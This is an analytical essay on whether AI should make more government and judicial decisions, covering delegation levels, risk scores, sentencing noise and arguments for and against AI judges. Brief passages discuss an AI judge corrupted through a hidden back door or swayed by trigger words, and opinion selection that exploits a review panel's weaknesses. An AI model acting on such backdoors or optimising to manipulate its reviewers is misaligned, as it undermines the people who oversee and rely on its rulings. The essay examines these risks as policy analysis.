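# Should AI Take a Larger Role in Government Decisions and Law-Making, and How Might That Role Change Over Time?

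## What government decisions involve, and how much of them AI can be given

Government officials already use artificial intelligence (AI) to search case law, summarise files, draft documents and sort benefit claims. Simpler software has done some of this work for decades. *Automated Decision-making and Good Administration* (Røhl, 2023) cites a 1991 account of partly automated social security schemes in Britain. Newer systems can also read a case file and write a judgment in ordinary language, which raises the question of whether AI should make more of the decisions itself.

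Delegation here means giving an AI system all or part of a decision that a public official or body has the legal power to make. In advisory use, AI supplies information, a draft or a recommendation, and a person decides. The two are harder to separate than they seem, partly because passing a law or deciding a case involves several quite different tasks.

### The steps of a decision

To make a law on electric scooters, someone first chooses the problem to address, such as injuries on pavements rather than bus fares. Officials gather evidence from hospitals, police and riders. Drafters turn the policy into a bill, and analysts estimate its effects, such as how many injuries a limit of 20 km/h would prevent and how much time riders would lose. Committees and members amend the text, perhaps to exempt disabled riders, and then the chamber votes.

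Legislative judgement is the choice of which aims and trade-offs become law. Most of it happens in choosing which problem to address, amending and voting, but some happens in work that looks technical. A drafter who defines "scooter" decides who falls under the law, and an analyst who puts a price on a rider's lost minutes weighs convenience against safety. A tool that only summarises can stay further from such choices. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026) proposes such a tool, which would give citizens an overview of a parliament's debates, reports, bills and amendments.

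Judges work on one case at a time. Suppose a homeowner pays a painter $1,500, the paint peels within three months, and she sues for her money back. The painter blames damp in the wall. The judge finds the facts, such as whether the wall was damp and whether the painter warned her. The judge also interprets the law, deciding what a duty to work with reasonable care requires of a painter, and applies it to the facts. The judge may then have discretion over the remedy, such as a full refund, a partial refund or an order to repaint. Finally, the judge gives reasons, so that the loser can understand the result and a higher court can check it. All of this except the clerical work is judicial judgement, and its parts depend on one another because the judge does not know which facts matter until he or she has settled what reasonable care means.

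Far more people deal with the state through administrative decisions. Røhl defines an administrative decision as a legally binding decision on what is lawful in a specific case for a specific person or firm, such as granting unemployment benefit, refusing permission to build a house or refusing parole. To award a public contract, an official also has to rank several bidders against published criteria. Administrative decisions vary greatly in difficulty, and much of the variation comes from how the legislature wrote the law.

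A rule, such as a 20 km/h speed limit for scooters, fixes the result in advance, while a standard, such as a duty to ride with reasonable care, leaves the result to judgement. Software can apply a rule as soon as it has the facts. To code a standard, a programmer has to choose cut-offs beforehand, which turns the standard into a rule and moves the judgement from the official to the programmer. But Røhl notes that where a statute requires an authority to consider individual circumstances, the authority is not allowed to leave the decision to a system that cannot depart from its guidelines.

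### A ladder of delegation

AI can enter any of these steps with more or less authority. Six rungs cover the range.

1. Retrieval: AI finds material and a person does the rest. In 2023 a judge of India's Punjab and Haryana High Court consulted ChatGPT for background on the law of bail, though not on the facts or merits of the case, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *AI in courts and tribunals*, a study of options for the Australian state of Victoria.
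2. Drafting: AI writes a text that a person checks and adopts. Canadian courts have planned a pilot in which AI translates judgments and a translator reviews the result.
3. Recommendation: AI proposes an outcome, or a score that points towards one, and a person decides. Some American judges see a score from COMPAS, a program that estimates an offender's risk of reoffending, before they pass sentence.
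4. Default that a person may override: the output takes effect unless someone steps in. Several American states run benefit platforms, Florida's ACCESS among them, that apply eligibility rules automatically. Caseworkers often review a sample of the outputs before they become final, as Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, report.
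5. Decision with appeal to a person: the output binds at once, and whoever objects must ask for a human decision. Dutch software issues fines for minor traffic offences without an official's involvement, and the motorist can appeal.
6. Final decision: no person has the power to change the result. The nearest large example is private. In 2011 eBay's AI-assisted system resolved 60 million disputes between buyers and sellers, though such a ruling lacks the force of a court judgment.

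Engineers have used similar scales since 1978, when Sheridan and Verplank proposed ten levels of automation. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) lists them in order. At the first level, the computer offers no help. Over the next four, it offers a complete set of options, narrows them to a few, suggests one, and carries out the suggestion if the human approves. At the sixth, the human has a limited time to veto the computer's action. The last four levels have no veto and differ mainly in what the human learns afterwards. At the tenth, the computer "decides everything and acts autonomously, ignoring the human".

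*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) objects that a single scale implies more automation means less human control, when a good design can have a high degree of both. It also reports a refinement by later researchers, who split a task into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. This split suits government well because, for example, a benefits office can let software collect and compare tax records without human help while an official still makes the award.

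What AI can do is also separate from what the law lets it do. *The Delegation Divide* (2026) rates work tasks on four levels, from no meaningful role for an AI agent to full delegation, based only on what publicly available agents could technically do in October 2026. A task could be rated suitable for full delegation even if a statute limited AI to the second rung of the ladder above.

### One small claim, rung by rung

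Courts have already built online systems for disputes like the painter's. In Canada, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal starts with software that questions the parties, narrows the dispute and supplies the right forms. A second tool helps them negotiate. If that fails, a human facilitator tries to bring them to agreement, and a human tribunal member decides whatever remains. The whole process takes 90 days on average, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission.

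If the software only retrieves material, the judge asks it for the relevant consumer law and earlier cases about failed paintwork, then reads them and decides. The main danger is that the software misses a case or invents one. According to figures the Commission cites, even products built for lawyers may produce false material in 17 to 33 per cent of answers, but the judge can look up each citation.

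Drafting gives AI a larger part in the decision. The software condenses forty pages of messages, photographs and invoices into two and writes a draft judgment. If the summary omits the message in which the painter warned about damp, the judge may never consider it, even though she signs the judgment.

If the recommendation is to refund $900, she can still choose another amount, but she now needs a reason to depart from the recommendation. The Commission points to evidence that decision-makers struggle to tell when they should do so.

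The legal position changes when the $900 becomes a default, because the order no longer needs the judge's action and goes out unless she stops it within, say, ten days. With thirty such orders a day, she will read some closely and let others pass, and the painter cannot tell whether she read his closely.

If instead the program's order binds at once and either side may appeal, the parties, rather than the court, have to notice mistakes. The painter has to know that he can appeal, meet the deadline and think the money is worth a day's lost wages. Judges see only the cases of people who get that far, so a low number of appeals could mean that the program decides well or that few people manage to object. On the top rung, he has no one to appeal to. Only a change to the program or the law can correct the error, and it may come too late to help him.

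### How the systems reach an output

Rystrøm and colleagues sort government AI into five classes by what each lets officials and citizens inspect, contest or control. Most of the debate is about hand-coded rules, risk scores and large language models.

In a hand-coded system, programmers write the decision as explicit conditions. For example, a program might pay a benefit if an applicant's income is below a set amount and she has lived in the state for a year, and refuse it otherwise. The same facts always give the same answer, and an expert can trace why. Some scholars do not count such software as AI. It can still go wrong, because thousands of rules interact in ways nobody can keep track of, and because a rule that looks neutral can affect people differently depending on their circumstances. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that refuses benefits to anyone out of work for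 more than six months, which may catch women on maternity leave.

A risk score is a statistical estimate, such as the chance that a defendant will miss court, that an official receives as a number or a category. Here the programmers do not write the rule. They supply past records, and the system learns which facts went with which outcomes. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a tool of this sort to score families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. Its method, logistic regression, multiplies each recorded fact *x* by a learned weight *w* and adds the results to a total:

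*z* = *w*₀ + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

It then converts the total into a probability, *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)). A total of 0 gives 50 per cent, and a total of −2 gives about 12 per cent. An auditor can read the weights and see which facts raise a score. Someone still has to decide how high a score must be before a social worker visits, weighing missed abuse against needless intrusion, because the formula does not set that threshold.

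Other learned systems, such as deep neural networks, pick up subtler patterns, but even experts can't interpret their weights, so auditors have to run test cases and check the outputs.

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system, trained on text, that answers questions, summarises and drafts in ordinary language. It learns to predict the next fragment of a text from the fragments before it, and its developers then adapt it to follow instructions. To answer an official's question, it calculates a probability for each possible next fragment, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. It can look up statutes only if someone has connected it to a source of them. New York City gave business owners a chatbot of this kind, MyCity, without testing it enough on local law, and it produced advice that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, which is illegal.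 An LLM generates its explanations by the same process as its answers, so a fluent explanation may not reflect what produced the answer.

Developers can also turn an LLM into an agent by connecting it to databases and other software and letting it work through a task in repeated steps. Estonia is rebuilding its government chatbot, Bürokratt, to work more like an agent, so that it can query state records without waiting for an official to do so.

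A system's authority has little to do with how advanced it is. A program with a few hand-coded rules can issue a binding fine, while the most capable LLM in a courthouse may only be used to look up cases.

### When advice becomes the decision, and what makes a decision acceptable

A person's signature on a decision doesn't prove that the person made it, because they may have accepted a machine's output without enough checking. This tendency is called automation bias. *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, a briefing on the subject, warns that it can have legal consequences for a government department and harm the people affected by a poor decision.

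The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes a police example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In 2017, Durham Constabulary in England deployed a tool that classed suspects as at low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool. The account relies on observers' descriptions rather than a count of overrides, so it shows that advice can in effect become the decision, but not how often this happened. Officials may trust a tool blindly, but the EDPS notes that they may also fear the consequences of overriding a recommendation that later proves right. It recommends presuming that a system is automated wherever staff rely heavily on its recommendations, and supervising it accordingly. A tool's place on the ladder therefore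 depends on how officials use it rather than on the role its manual describes.

A decision is legitimate if people have reason to accept it because of who made it, how they made it or what it achieves. The homeowner and the painter might accept a ruling because the judge holds office under a law passed by an elected legislature, because she heard both of them and explained her decision, or because she got the answer right, quickly and cheaply. AI can strengthen one of these grounds while weakening another. A program that settled small claims in an hour with fewer errors than a judge would do well on results, but that would not settle who gave it the power to decide or whether the reasons given for its rulings were the real ones.

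Procedure is the ground that designers can influence most. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) draws on American administrative law to argue that AI systems with governing tasks should have to give reasons, follow established procedures and respond to public comments. On this view, public participation improves the decision as well as its standing, because the people affected often know things that the agency does not.

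As of late 2026, governments commonly use AI for advice, but outside routine administration, such as traffic fines and student grants, AI rarely makes decisions without a person. A 2024 survey by Britain's National Audit Office, cited in Mark and Morison's *Governing AI Decision-Making* (2025), found that 37 per cent of the 87 government bodies that replied already used AI, and about 70 per cent were piloting or planning it. In some places the line between advising and deciding is less clear. *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (2026), a comparison of 30 deployments, found federal programmes in which an algorithm's output was already the primary input to the decision.

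## Arguments for giving AI more of the decision

Advocates of AI decision-making compare it with the officials people actually deal with, who disagree with one another, run late and sometimes take bribes. Few claim that it would outdo the best judges or ministers. In *Chief Justice Robots*, Volokh (2019) argues that a program need only match the average person it would replace, which for a supreme court means the experienced judges who would otherwise get the job. On this view, AI's mistakes count against it only if they are more frequent or more serious than those people's mistakes.

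### Consistency

Two people with the same record who commit the same crime should get about the same sentence. Human judges often don't achieve this, but a program can give the same answer whenever it receives the same facts. Supporters therefore argue that a program would treat people more fairly, provided its answers are about right.

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein present evidence that people judge the same case differently, and discuss algorithms as one of several remedies. They draw on American experiments in which judges sentenced the same offenders on paper. In a 1974 study of 50 federal judges, sentences in one extortion case ranged from three to twenty years. In a 1981 study, 208 federal judges considered 16 invented cases and unanimously chose prison in only three. The judges knew the sentences were hypothetical and had not met a defendant or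 heard a lawyer, so the spread in real courts may be larger or smaller.

To compare this scatter with other mistakes, the three authors use a standard formula:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the distance between the average judgement and the right one. Noise is the standard deviation of the judgements, which measures how widely they scatter around their average. If *t* is the right answer, *x* is one judgement and *m* is the average judgement, then the error *x* − *t* equals (*m* − *t*) + (*x* − *m*). Squaring it gives (*m* − *t*)² + (*x* − *m*)² + 2(*m* − *t*)(*x* − *m*). The last term averages to zero because the deviations *x* − *m* do, so the average squared error is bias squared plus noise squared.

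Suppose the right sentence for a certain kind of burglary is 24 months. Judges' sentences average 24 months, with a standard deviation of 12 months, while a model gives every burglar 30 months.

| | Average sentence | Bias | Noise | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 24 months | 0 | 12 | 144 |
| Model | 30 months | 6 | 0 | 36 |

The model does much better than the judges, and would do so to some degree with any bias under 12 months. If the judges' sentences follow a bell curve, the judge's sentence would be further from 24 months than the model's for about 62 per cent of burglars.

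Across 1,000 burglars, the model adds 6,000 months of undeserved prison time. The judges' errors cancel out in total, although a burglar who draws a harsh judge still serves too long. The model's error is also harder to notice. A defence lawyer can point to a lighter sentence from another judge, but has no lighter sentence to cite if every burglar gets 30 months. Squared error counts six months too many the same as six months too few, which many legal systems would reject.

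A known bias is easy to correct, though. An engineer who learns that a model's sentences are six months too long can subtract six months, but no such adjustment would remove the variation among hundreds of judges. Bias is therefore less worrying than variation where officials can check decisions against a known outcome, and more worrying where they can't. In sentencing, they mostly can't. Researchers can measure variation by giving two judges the same file, but to measure bias they need to know the right sentence, and people disagree about that.

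Some variation may also reflect good judgement. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, separates three things that can move a judge's prediction about a defendant: recorded facts that a program also has, such as age and criminal history; information the program lacks, such as remorse or a gang tattoo; and noise, including the judge's fatigue. An analyst who has only the recorded facts will count a judge's response to genuine remorse as noise. This can't explain the spread in the paper experiments, where every judge had the same file, but it could inflate estimates of noise from real court records.

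For a few legal tasks, researchers can check predictions against a known right answer. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, hid a negotiated term in real contracts and asked LLMs and groups of people to predict it from the rest. LLMs got 88 per cent right and seasoned lawyers 59 per cent. The models were nearly perfect where the hidden term was commercially normal, but right only about 60 per cent of the time where the parties had made an unusual choice. They still beat every human group on those deals. Even so, a court that relied on them would make most of its mistakes at the expense of people with unusual arrangements. Filling in one clause is also a much narrower job than deciding a case.

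Some AI also lacks the consistency that the argument assumes. Jonathan Choi, whose work Arbel and Hoffman cite, argues that LLM judgements are highly sensitive to the wording of the prompt and the choice of model. A legislature that mainly wants uniform sentences could instead write tighter sentencing guidelines, which need no AI.

### Capacity

People with good claims often wait a long time for a decision, and some never bring the claim because they can't afford to. If software can decide more cases cheaply, an adequate ruling this month may be worth more to them than a better one in two years. Volokh thinks this could win over a sceptical public, since many people already see the courts as slow and biased towards those who can pay for good lawyers.

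Letting software decide a small share of cases could turn a court's growing backlog into a shrinking one. A small-claims court that receives 1,100 claims a month and can hear 1,000 would have 3,600 waiting after three years, and a new claimant would wait more than three and a half months. If software decided the simplest 110 claims each month, judges would have only 990 left to hear and the backlog would begin to shrink. But it would grow again if more than ten of those 110 came back on appeal, or if cheaper rulings encouraged debt collectors to file more claims.

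The idea that the alternative to a computer is often no service at all goes back at least to D'Amato's *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?* (1977). He applied it first to psychotherapy. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had written DOCTOR, a program that imitated a therapist by turning patients' statements back into questions, and was appalled when some psychiatrists wanted to use it on real patients. D'Amato replied that most people could not afford a human therapist, so banning the program would leave them with nobody.

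He did not think the same reasoning applied to courts. The parties do not pay the judge, and small claims usually depend on disputed facts, which a computer of his day could not settle. Governments can also shorten queues by hiring more judges. If they instead buy software only for small claims and benefit appeals, a program will decide poorer people's cases while judges still hear companies' large disputes. That may still be better than no hearing, but the government should have to show that people would otherwise have gone without one.

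### D'Amato's computer

D'Amato proposed starting with disputes over procedure, which court may hear a case, and which state's law applies, since these have low stakes and high legal bills. He observed that one side nearly always gains by dragging out such disputes, because it has the weaker case on the merits. He thought most people would prefer a cheap and prompt answer to these questions over a perfect one, though not in a death penalty case.

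His program would use multiple regression, which estimates a weight for each fact from past cases, much as Allegheny County's risk score does. Researchers would read every reported case and enter the facts that had mattered to the court. They would also enter the winner, coded as +1 for the plaintiff and −1 for the defendant. A lawyer with a new dispute would type in its facts and receive a score. A score of 0.9 would mean that past cases strongly favour the plaintiff, while a score near zero would mean that they are split. A higher court could review every case that scored within a narrow range around zero, for example between −0.05 and 0.05, and the researchers would add its ruling to the data. Juries would still find the facts, and the legislature could change the program at any time by changing the law.

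D'Amato called this a theoretical exercise, and it rests on the bold assumption that existing law determines an answer to every case. He also warned that precedent would stop developing, that litigants might feel dehumanised if computers went on to decide the merits of cases, and that a machine without empathy could reach bizarre results in those decisions.

A deeper problem is that a score near zero can show that past courts disagreed, but not that they agreed on a bad rule. In one of his own examples, a passenger from Wisconsin sued over a car accident in Nebraska, whose law would probably have barred her claim. A long line of Wisconsin precedents applied the law of the place where the injury happened. In 1965 the Wisconsin Supreme Court overruled them and applied Wisconsin law, because everyone involved, including the insurer, was based there. A program fitted to the older cases would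 have given a confident score for Nebraska law, far outside the range that triggers review.

D'Amato suggested a second calculation, which would compare the case with earlier judicial statements of public policy and let a human court make the final decision. But he admitted that courts often state a policy for the first time when a case raises it. He also doubted that the Wisconsin ruling was fair, since the insurer might have based its premiums on the old rule. His plan suits areas where people value a settled answer more than an improved one, as long as someone other than the program can choose which cases to reopen.

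### Bribery and favour

Friendship, ambition and money can sway human officials. Volokh gives the examples of judges who favour lawyers they know, donors to their election campaigns, or a president who might promote them. He also cites an account of an undercover investigation in Chicago, according to which half the judges in the country's largest circuit court system could be bribed in the 1970s and 1980s. Software has no use for money or promotion, so giving it the decision should remove those motives. Albania's government made this argument when it gave Diella, an AI "minister", a role in public contracts in 2025.

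But the people who build the software and set it up can take bribes. Suppose a program scores two bids for a road contract on price and experience, each out of 100. Bidder A gets 90 for price and 50 for experience, and bidder B gets 70 and 85. If price counts for 60 per cent of the total, B wins by 76 to 74. If an official raises that to 70 per cent, A wins by 78 to 74.5. The official has picked the winner by choosing the weights, even though the program applied the same rule to both firms.

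Volokh takes seriously the danger that people could manipulate an AI judge. An outsider could alter its code, a designer could sell access to a hidden back door, or the head of the company that built it could order changes to help him in his own lawsuits. One program may handle most of the cases in a state, so someone would gain far more by corrupting it than by bribing one judge. Litigants might also discover words that happen to sway its rulings.

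Volokh's remedies partly conflict. If the government publishes the program, advocacy groups can test it for bias, but a rich litigant can also run thousands of versions of a claim to find one that wins. The conflict is easier to manage in public contracting, because an agency can fix and publish the weights before anyone bids and let the losers rerun the scoring. Volokh also suggests having several independently built programs vote, so that a corrupt insider at one company could not decide the result alone. Without such checks, AI may only reduce the number of people a briber has to pay.

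### Opinions that persuade experts

Volokh argues that no one should object to a program deciding cases if experts find its opinions as convincing as those of human judges. He reasons that people want sound decisions from a judge, and that they have no better sign of a sound decision than that it persuades competent, sceptical readers. He concludes that a program that persuades such readers as often as human judges do is as good a judge. He presented this as a thought experiment, since no program in 2019 could write such opinions.

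He would test the program with a contest named after John Henry, the railway worker of American legend who raced a steam drill. Several human judges and the program would decide the same cases. A panel, perhaps of retired judges, would read the opinions without knowing who wrote which, and the program would pass if it persuaded them at least as often as the average contestant. Fact-finding needs a different contest, in which the competitors watch recorded testimony and the organisers already know which witnesses lied.

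Volokh argues that a program able to write winning briefs could judge with little extra machinery. It would write the most persuasive opinion it could for each possible result *r*, estimate how persuasive each opinion *M*(*r*) is, and issue the one with the highest score:

chosen result = the *r* for which *P*(*M*(*r*)) is greatest

In a dispute over peeling paint, an AI judge might write one opinion for a full refund, one for $900 and one for nothing, then issue the one that scored best. Courts would give it this role in stages, much as a law firm promotes an associate to partner once her drafts rarely need correction. Businesses could first try it as an arbitrator under contracts they had freely signed. Volokh thinks full AI judges in American courts would generally require constitutional change.

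Volokh argues that what matters is whether an AI judge's ruling fits the rules. He is answering Kerr and Mathen (2014), who object in *Chief Justice John Roberts is a Robot* that a machine cannot truly follow a rule, because doing so requires sharing in the social life that gives rules their meaning, and a machine was not raised in that life. Volokh is also untroubled by whether an AI judge's stated reasons are its real ones, since human judges often can't tell why they believed a witness either.

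Volokh's selection method is harder to defend. A program that picks the opinion that scores highest for persuasion will favor opinions that exploit the panel's weaknesses as well as those that appeal to its good sense. Volokh partly concedes this, noting that opinions that develop the law often depend on predictions, such as how landlords would react to a new duty, and that a panel may accept a bad prediction because its members share the mistake. He replies that people choose human judges on equally fallible impressions. But a human candidate does not draft an opinion for every outcome and rank them by how likely they are to persuade the selectors.

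A panel that reads only the opinion also can't see what the opinion leaves out. An opinion ordering the painter to refund $900 could be convincing and never mention his message about the damp. To catch such omissions, the panel would have to read the whole file, which makes the test slower and more expensive. Once a program has passed, Volokh's promotion replaces routine review of each draft with one general verdict on its work. That verdict may rest on a sample with few unusual cases. Courts could reduce that risk by sending the panel a random selection of later rulings, with their files.

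AI rulings could persuade retired judges and still leave the law unclear to everyone else. *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (Re and Solow-Niederman, 2019) warns that AI adjudication tends to make the legal system harder to understand and more alienating. Volokh accepts that public rejection could be reason enough not to use AI judges, but he expects attitudes to soften, as they did towards in vitro fertilisation. Approval of the procedure among Americans rose from 26 per cent in a 1969 poll to 60 per cent in 1978.

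### A specific instruction for each situation

AI could also change what legislatures write. At present they choose between rules, which fit some situations badly, and standards, which leave people unsure what the law requires. Casey and Niblett (2017) argue in *The Death of Rules and Standards* that prediction and communication technology will make this choice unnecessary. They expect lawmakers to set a goal and machines to translate it into a "vast catalog of simple commands", or micro-directives. A scooter rider, for example, would no longer have to obey a fixed limit of 20 km/h or work out what reasonable care requires. Her handlebar display would show a limit of 12 km/h on a wet street outside a school and 24 km/h on an empty cycle path.

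To produce those numbers, the machine needs a goal that it can calculate with, and "ride safely" will not do. Suppose it minimises the combined cost of lost time and injuries on a street where people ride *D* kilometres a day. At speed *v* they spend *D*/*v* hours travelling, and each hour has a value *w*. Suppose also that the daily cost of injuries rises with the square of speed, as *kv*². The total is

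*C*(*v*) = *wD*/*v* + *kv*²

and it is lowest where *v*³ = *wD*/(2*k*). If the best speed is 16 km/h at one value of an hour, doubling that value raises it by about 26 per cent, to roughly 20 km/h. Whoever enters *w* has set the speed limit, and may be a contractor whom no one elected.

Casey and Niblett would leave goals to lawmakers, who could in principle vote on *w*. That would be more open than today's practice, in which an analyst may choose the figure and few legislators notice. But legislators often settle on a phrase like "reasonable care" because they can't agree on the trade-off behind it, and micro-directives would force them to agree or let someone else choose. The rules would also be harder for riders to learn and challenge. A rider can learn a 20 km/h limit once and argue in court about whether she broke it. To challenge an instruction that applied to one street for four minutes,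 she would need to know what the system had measured and how it had weighed the results. Micro-directives look most useful where the aim is uncontroversial and people can measure the result, as with the timing of traffic lights.

### Sætra's limited defence of AI technocracy

In *A Shallow Defence of a Technocracy of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Henrik Skaug Sætra extends the division between human goals and machine methods to government as a whole. He argues that politics requires people to process large amounts of information and weigh distant consequences, and that AI has already surpassed people at some tasks of that kind. If AI became able to form good policy and citizens kept control of society's direction and basic goals, letting AI choose the means could make government more efficient and even improve participation.

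Sætra's defence is "shallow" because he assumes the capability and then asks whether political theory rules the arrangement out. He considers objections about participation, legitimacy, the lack of morality in machines, transparency and accountability. He concludes that none is fatal as long as people keep control mechanisms and a backup.

Much depends on whether goals and means can be separated as neatly as his argument requires. Nearly every voter wants fewer scooter injuries and quick journeys, but voters disagree about how many extra minutes of travel they would accept to avoid an injury. An AI that chooses the means has to make that trade-off thousands of times a year. Many people also discover what they want only when a measure affects their own street. To have useful control over the direction of policy, citizens would have to be able to see and change those trade-offs as well as the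 broad goals, and that would return a good part of legislative judgement to them and their representatives.

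## Arguments for keeping the decision with people

Sætra assumed a very capable AI and still left society's basic goals to citizens. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the therapy program DOCTOR, wanted people to keep more than that. In 1976 he argued that computers should never make certain decisions, however able they become, because they lack compassion and wisdom. Most everyday complaints about government AI, such as that it invents precedents or learns from skewed police records, are only reasons to wait for a better program. Weizenbaum's argument would still apply to the better program.

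One could reply that if wisdom means reaching wise results, a program may one day reach them as often as judges do, and a blind contest like Volokh's could show it. If wisdom is instead something in the judge's mind that doesn't affect the ruling, a tenant facing eviction has little reason to care about it. Someone who agrees with Weizenbaum could answer that a prison sentence expresses a community's condemnation of one of its members, and that only a being who could go to prison understands what the sentence takes away. This answer has some force for criminal punishment but almost none for a pension calculation. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, name Weizenbaum as a predecessor but base their own argument on who is accountable for the decision.

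### Who answers for a decision

Zeynep Engin and David Hand introduced the idea of a "non-delegable core" in *The Non-Delegable Core* (2025). It consists of the functions that democratic legitimacy requires to stay under human authority, even if AI could perform them well. According to Engin and colleagues, a decision belongs to the core if it involves fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences, or moral judgement that nobody could fully specify in advance. Taking a child into care plausibly meets all four tests. A person must take part in making such decisions, because reviewing the output afterwards is not enough.

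The argument starts from the claim that power over people is legitimate only if someone is responsible for its use, and that this must be a person or institution that others can sanction, remove or overrule. Officials can log a program's outputs, inspect its logic and audit its results, which makes it answerable in a limited sense, but a program can't bear responsibility. If a program has final authority over a decision, nobody is responsible for that decision. The argument doesn't depend on how good the program's output is, so it would still apply to better AI.

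Engin and colleagues argue that core decisions are exactly those that rules written in advance don't settle. This is their answer to the objection that each of a program's outputs might count as a human decision, because a legislature passed the statute and an official approved the software. Suppose a statute allows social workers to remove a child for "serious neglect", and a mother has left her ten-year-old alone for two nights to sit with her dying father. No legislator decided that case, so if a program decides it, the people who wrote the statute can't claim the decision as theirs.

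This answer works for moral judgement but much less well for the other three tests. Read literally, the test of coercive power would cover every parking ticket and speeding fine. But once a camera has recorded a motorist's speed, a clear rule leaves nothing open, because the legislature has already decided that the motorist pays. Similarly, no one needs to be present each time software checks that a voter is over eighteen. Where the rule settles the case, it seems to be enough that people wrote the rule, provided that a person can correct the facts and deal with exceptions. Engin and colleagues leave the exact boundary in fields such as welfare and immigration to later work.

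Government ministers are a harder problem for the theory. By convention, a minister is responsible for every decision made under her authority, including thousands she never sees. If she can answer for a clerk she has never met, perhaps she can answer for a program she approved. But the clerk is also responsible for his own decisions. If a program decides instead, the minister still answers for the policy and the purchase, but no one answers for having weighed this mother's case.

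Whether that matters depends on whether accountability is meant to correct bad administration or to give the mother someone who judged her case and must defend the result. Holding an agency's head to a published error rate may do the first better than asking whether one overworked caseworker was careless, but it can't do the second. Yet if a program would halve the number of wrongful removals, keeping the decision with social workers would mean that some families lose children they would otherwise have kept. Engin and colleagues accept that a state also fails the public when it declines to use a system that would materially improve outcomes, but their theory doesn't establish how large an improvement would justify giving up a human decision-maker.

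They think a second AI system that checks the first doesn't solve this, because it lengthens the chain of authority without ending it in a person. The second system could still catch mistakes, so it may help the person who decides. They also extend the core to patterns across many decisions. A benefits system might make a million defensible awards and still disadvantage one group in a way that no one could see from a single file. To address such patterns, they ask for a body with the power to monitor and correct them, rather than a person in each decision. AI could do much of that monitoring.

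### Taking part and understanding

A person can be responsible for a decision that nobody affected by it understands. Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms collect and organise the information behind decisions, and so shape what people within the system can do. He intends the word to be neutral. He sets aside the worry that such systems gather data in secret, and concentrates on the worry that they work in ways people can't follow. His argument has two premises:

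1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algocratic systems limits how far people can do either.

Danaher argues that relying on AI for government decisions threatens legitimacy. He models the argument on the philosopher David Estlund's case against epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. Estlund holds that even if some group does know best, it must justify its power to everyone else in terms they can understand.

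Danaher fears that public decisions could come to work like an Amazon warehouse. Software there puts each item wherever a shelf has room, so a book may sit beside a kettle. The workers know that the aim is efficiency, but they can't find anything unless the software plots a route for them. He argues that citizens need to know more about a tax system than that it picks out likely evaders. They must be able to examine and criticise the factors it uses, though they need not follow every calculation.

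He argues that governments will struggle to build systems that people can examine because companies and agencies keep the workings secret, learned models are hard to interpret, and each new program sits on top of others written by different teams. Better AI might make models easier to interpret. Secrecy is a legal and commercial choice, which a government could change by refusing to buy software it can't disclose.

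The best reply to Danaher is that government by human experts is already hard to understand. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, quotes Justice John Paul Stevens, who admitted during the US Supreme Court's deliberations on a technical pollution case: "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." A recent revision of the American limit on fine particles in the air took three years to change one number. The agency had to process 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page explanation. Caputo argues that AI could make it easy for courts, legislators and citizens to query records of that size and find the assumptions on which a conclusion depends.

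His conditions would require agencies to keep a dossier on each system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions, and to follow a new public procedure whenever an update in effect amended the rule the system applies. Courts would defer to an agency only if it had audited its tools against set standards. These are only proposals, and they depend on explanations that match what the system did, which an LLM's fluent account may not. Still, they make Danaher's second premise look less secure than it did in 2016, at least where it concerns understanding.

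A claimant may understand perfectly why a program refused her and still have had no chance to participate in the decision and change the result. A risk score with twelve fixed inputs can't take account of any other fact, however relevant. An LLM can at least accept her story in her own words, and an agency could test whether new reasons change the result when they should. But no model can give her a say in which reasons count, because that depends on who makes the rules.

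Danaher himself doubts that governments should refuse these systems. Understaffed tax agencies miss connections in financial data that software can find, and software may avoid some of the prejudice in human profiling. He considers several ways of keeping people involved, from human review of algorithms to merging people with machines. He finds none convincing alone, though a combination might work.

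### A right to a human decision

Some laws and court rulings already address these worries by limiting automation in decisions about individuals. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that a risk score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community.

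The case of Catherine Taylor, of Arkansas, shows the appeal of such a right. She lost federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the mistake was discovered only when one conscientious official looked into the result. Huq (2020) retells her story in *A Right to a Human Decision* but argues that it doesn't justify a general right.

He tests four possible grounds for a right to a human decision. On accuracy, he notes that American law promises people a process with an acceptably low error rate, not a correct result in every case. He finds that machine-learning tools often make fewer mistakes than people on tasks both can do. On participation, he points out that most defendants act through lawyers, so the law seems to protect their choice of representative more than their personal involvement. He also considers whether the state owes people individual,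 reasoned treatment, and whether machine decisions harm society in ways that build up over time. He concludes that none of the four supports a general right to a human decision.

Such a right can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. In 2018, Flint, Michigan, dropped a highly effective machine-learning tool for locating defective water pipes. Under community pressure, the city went back to having people choose where to look, and they found far fewer defective pipes.

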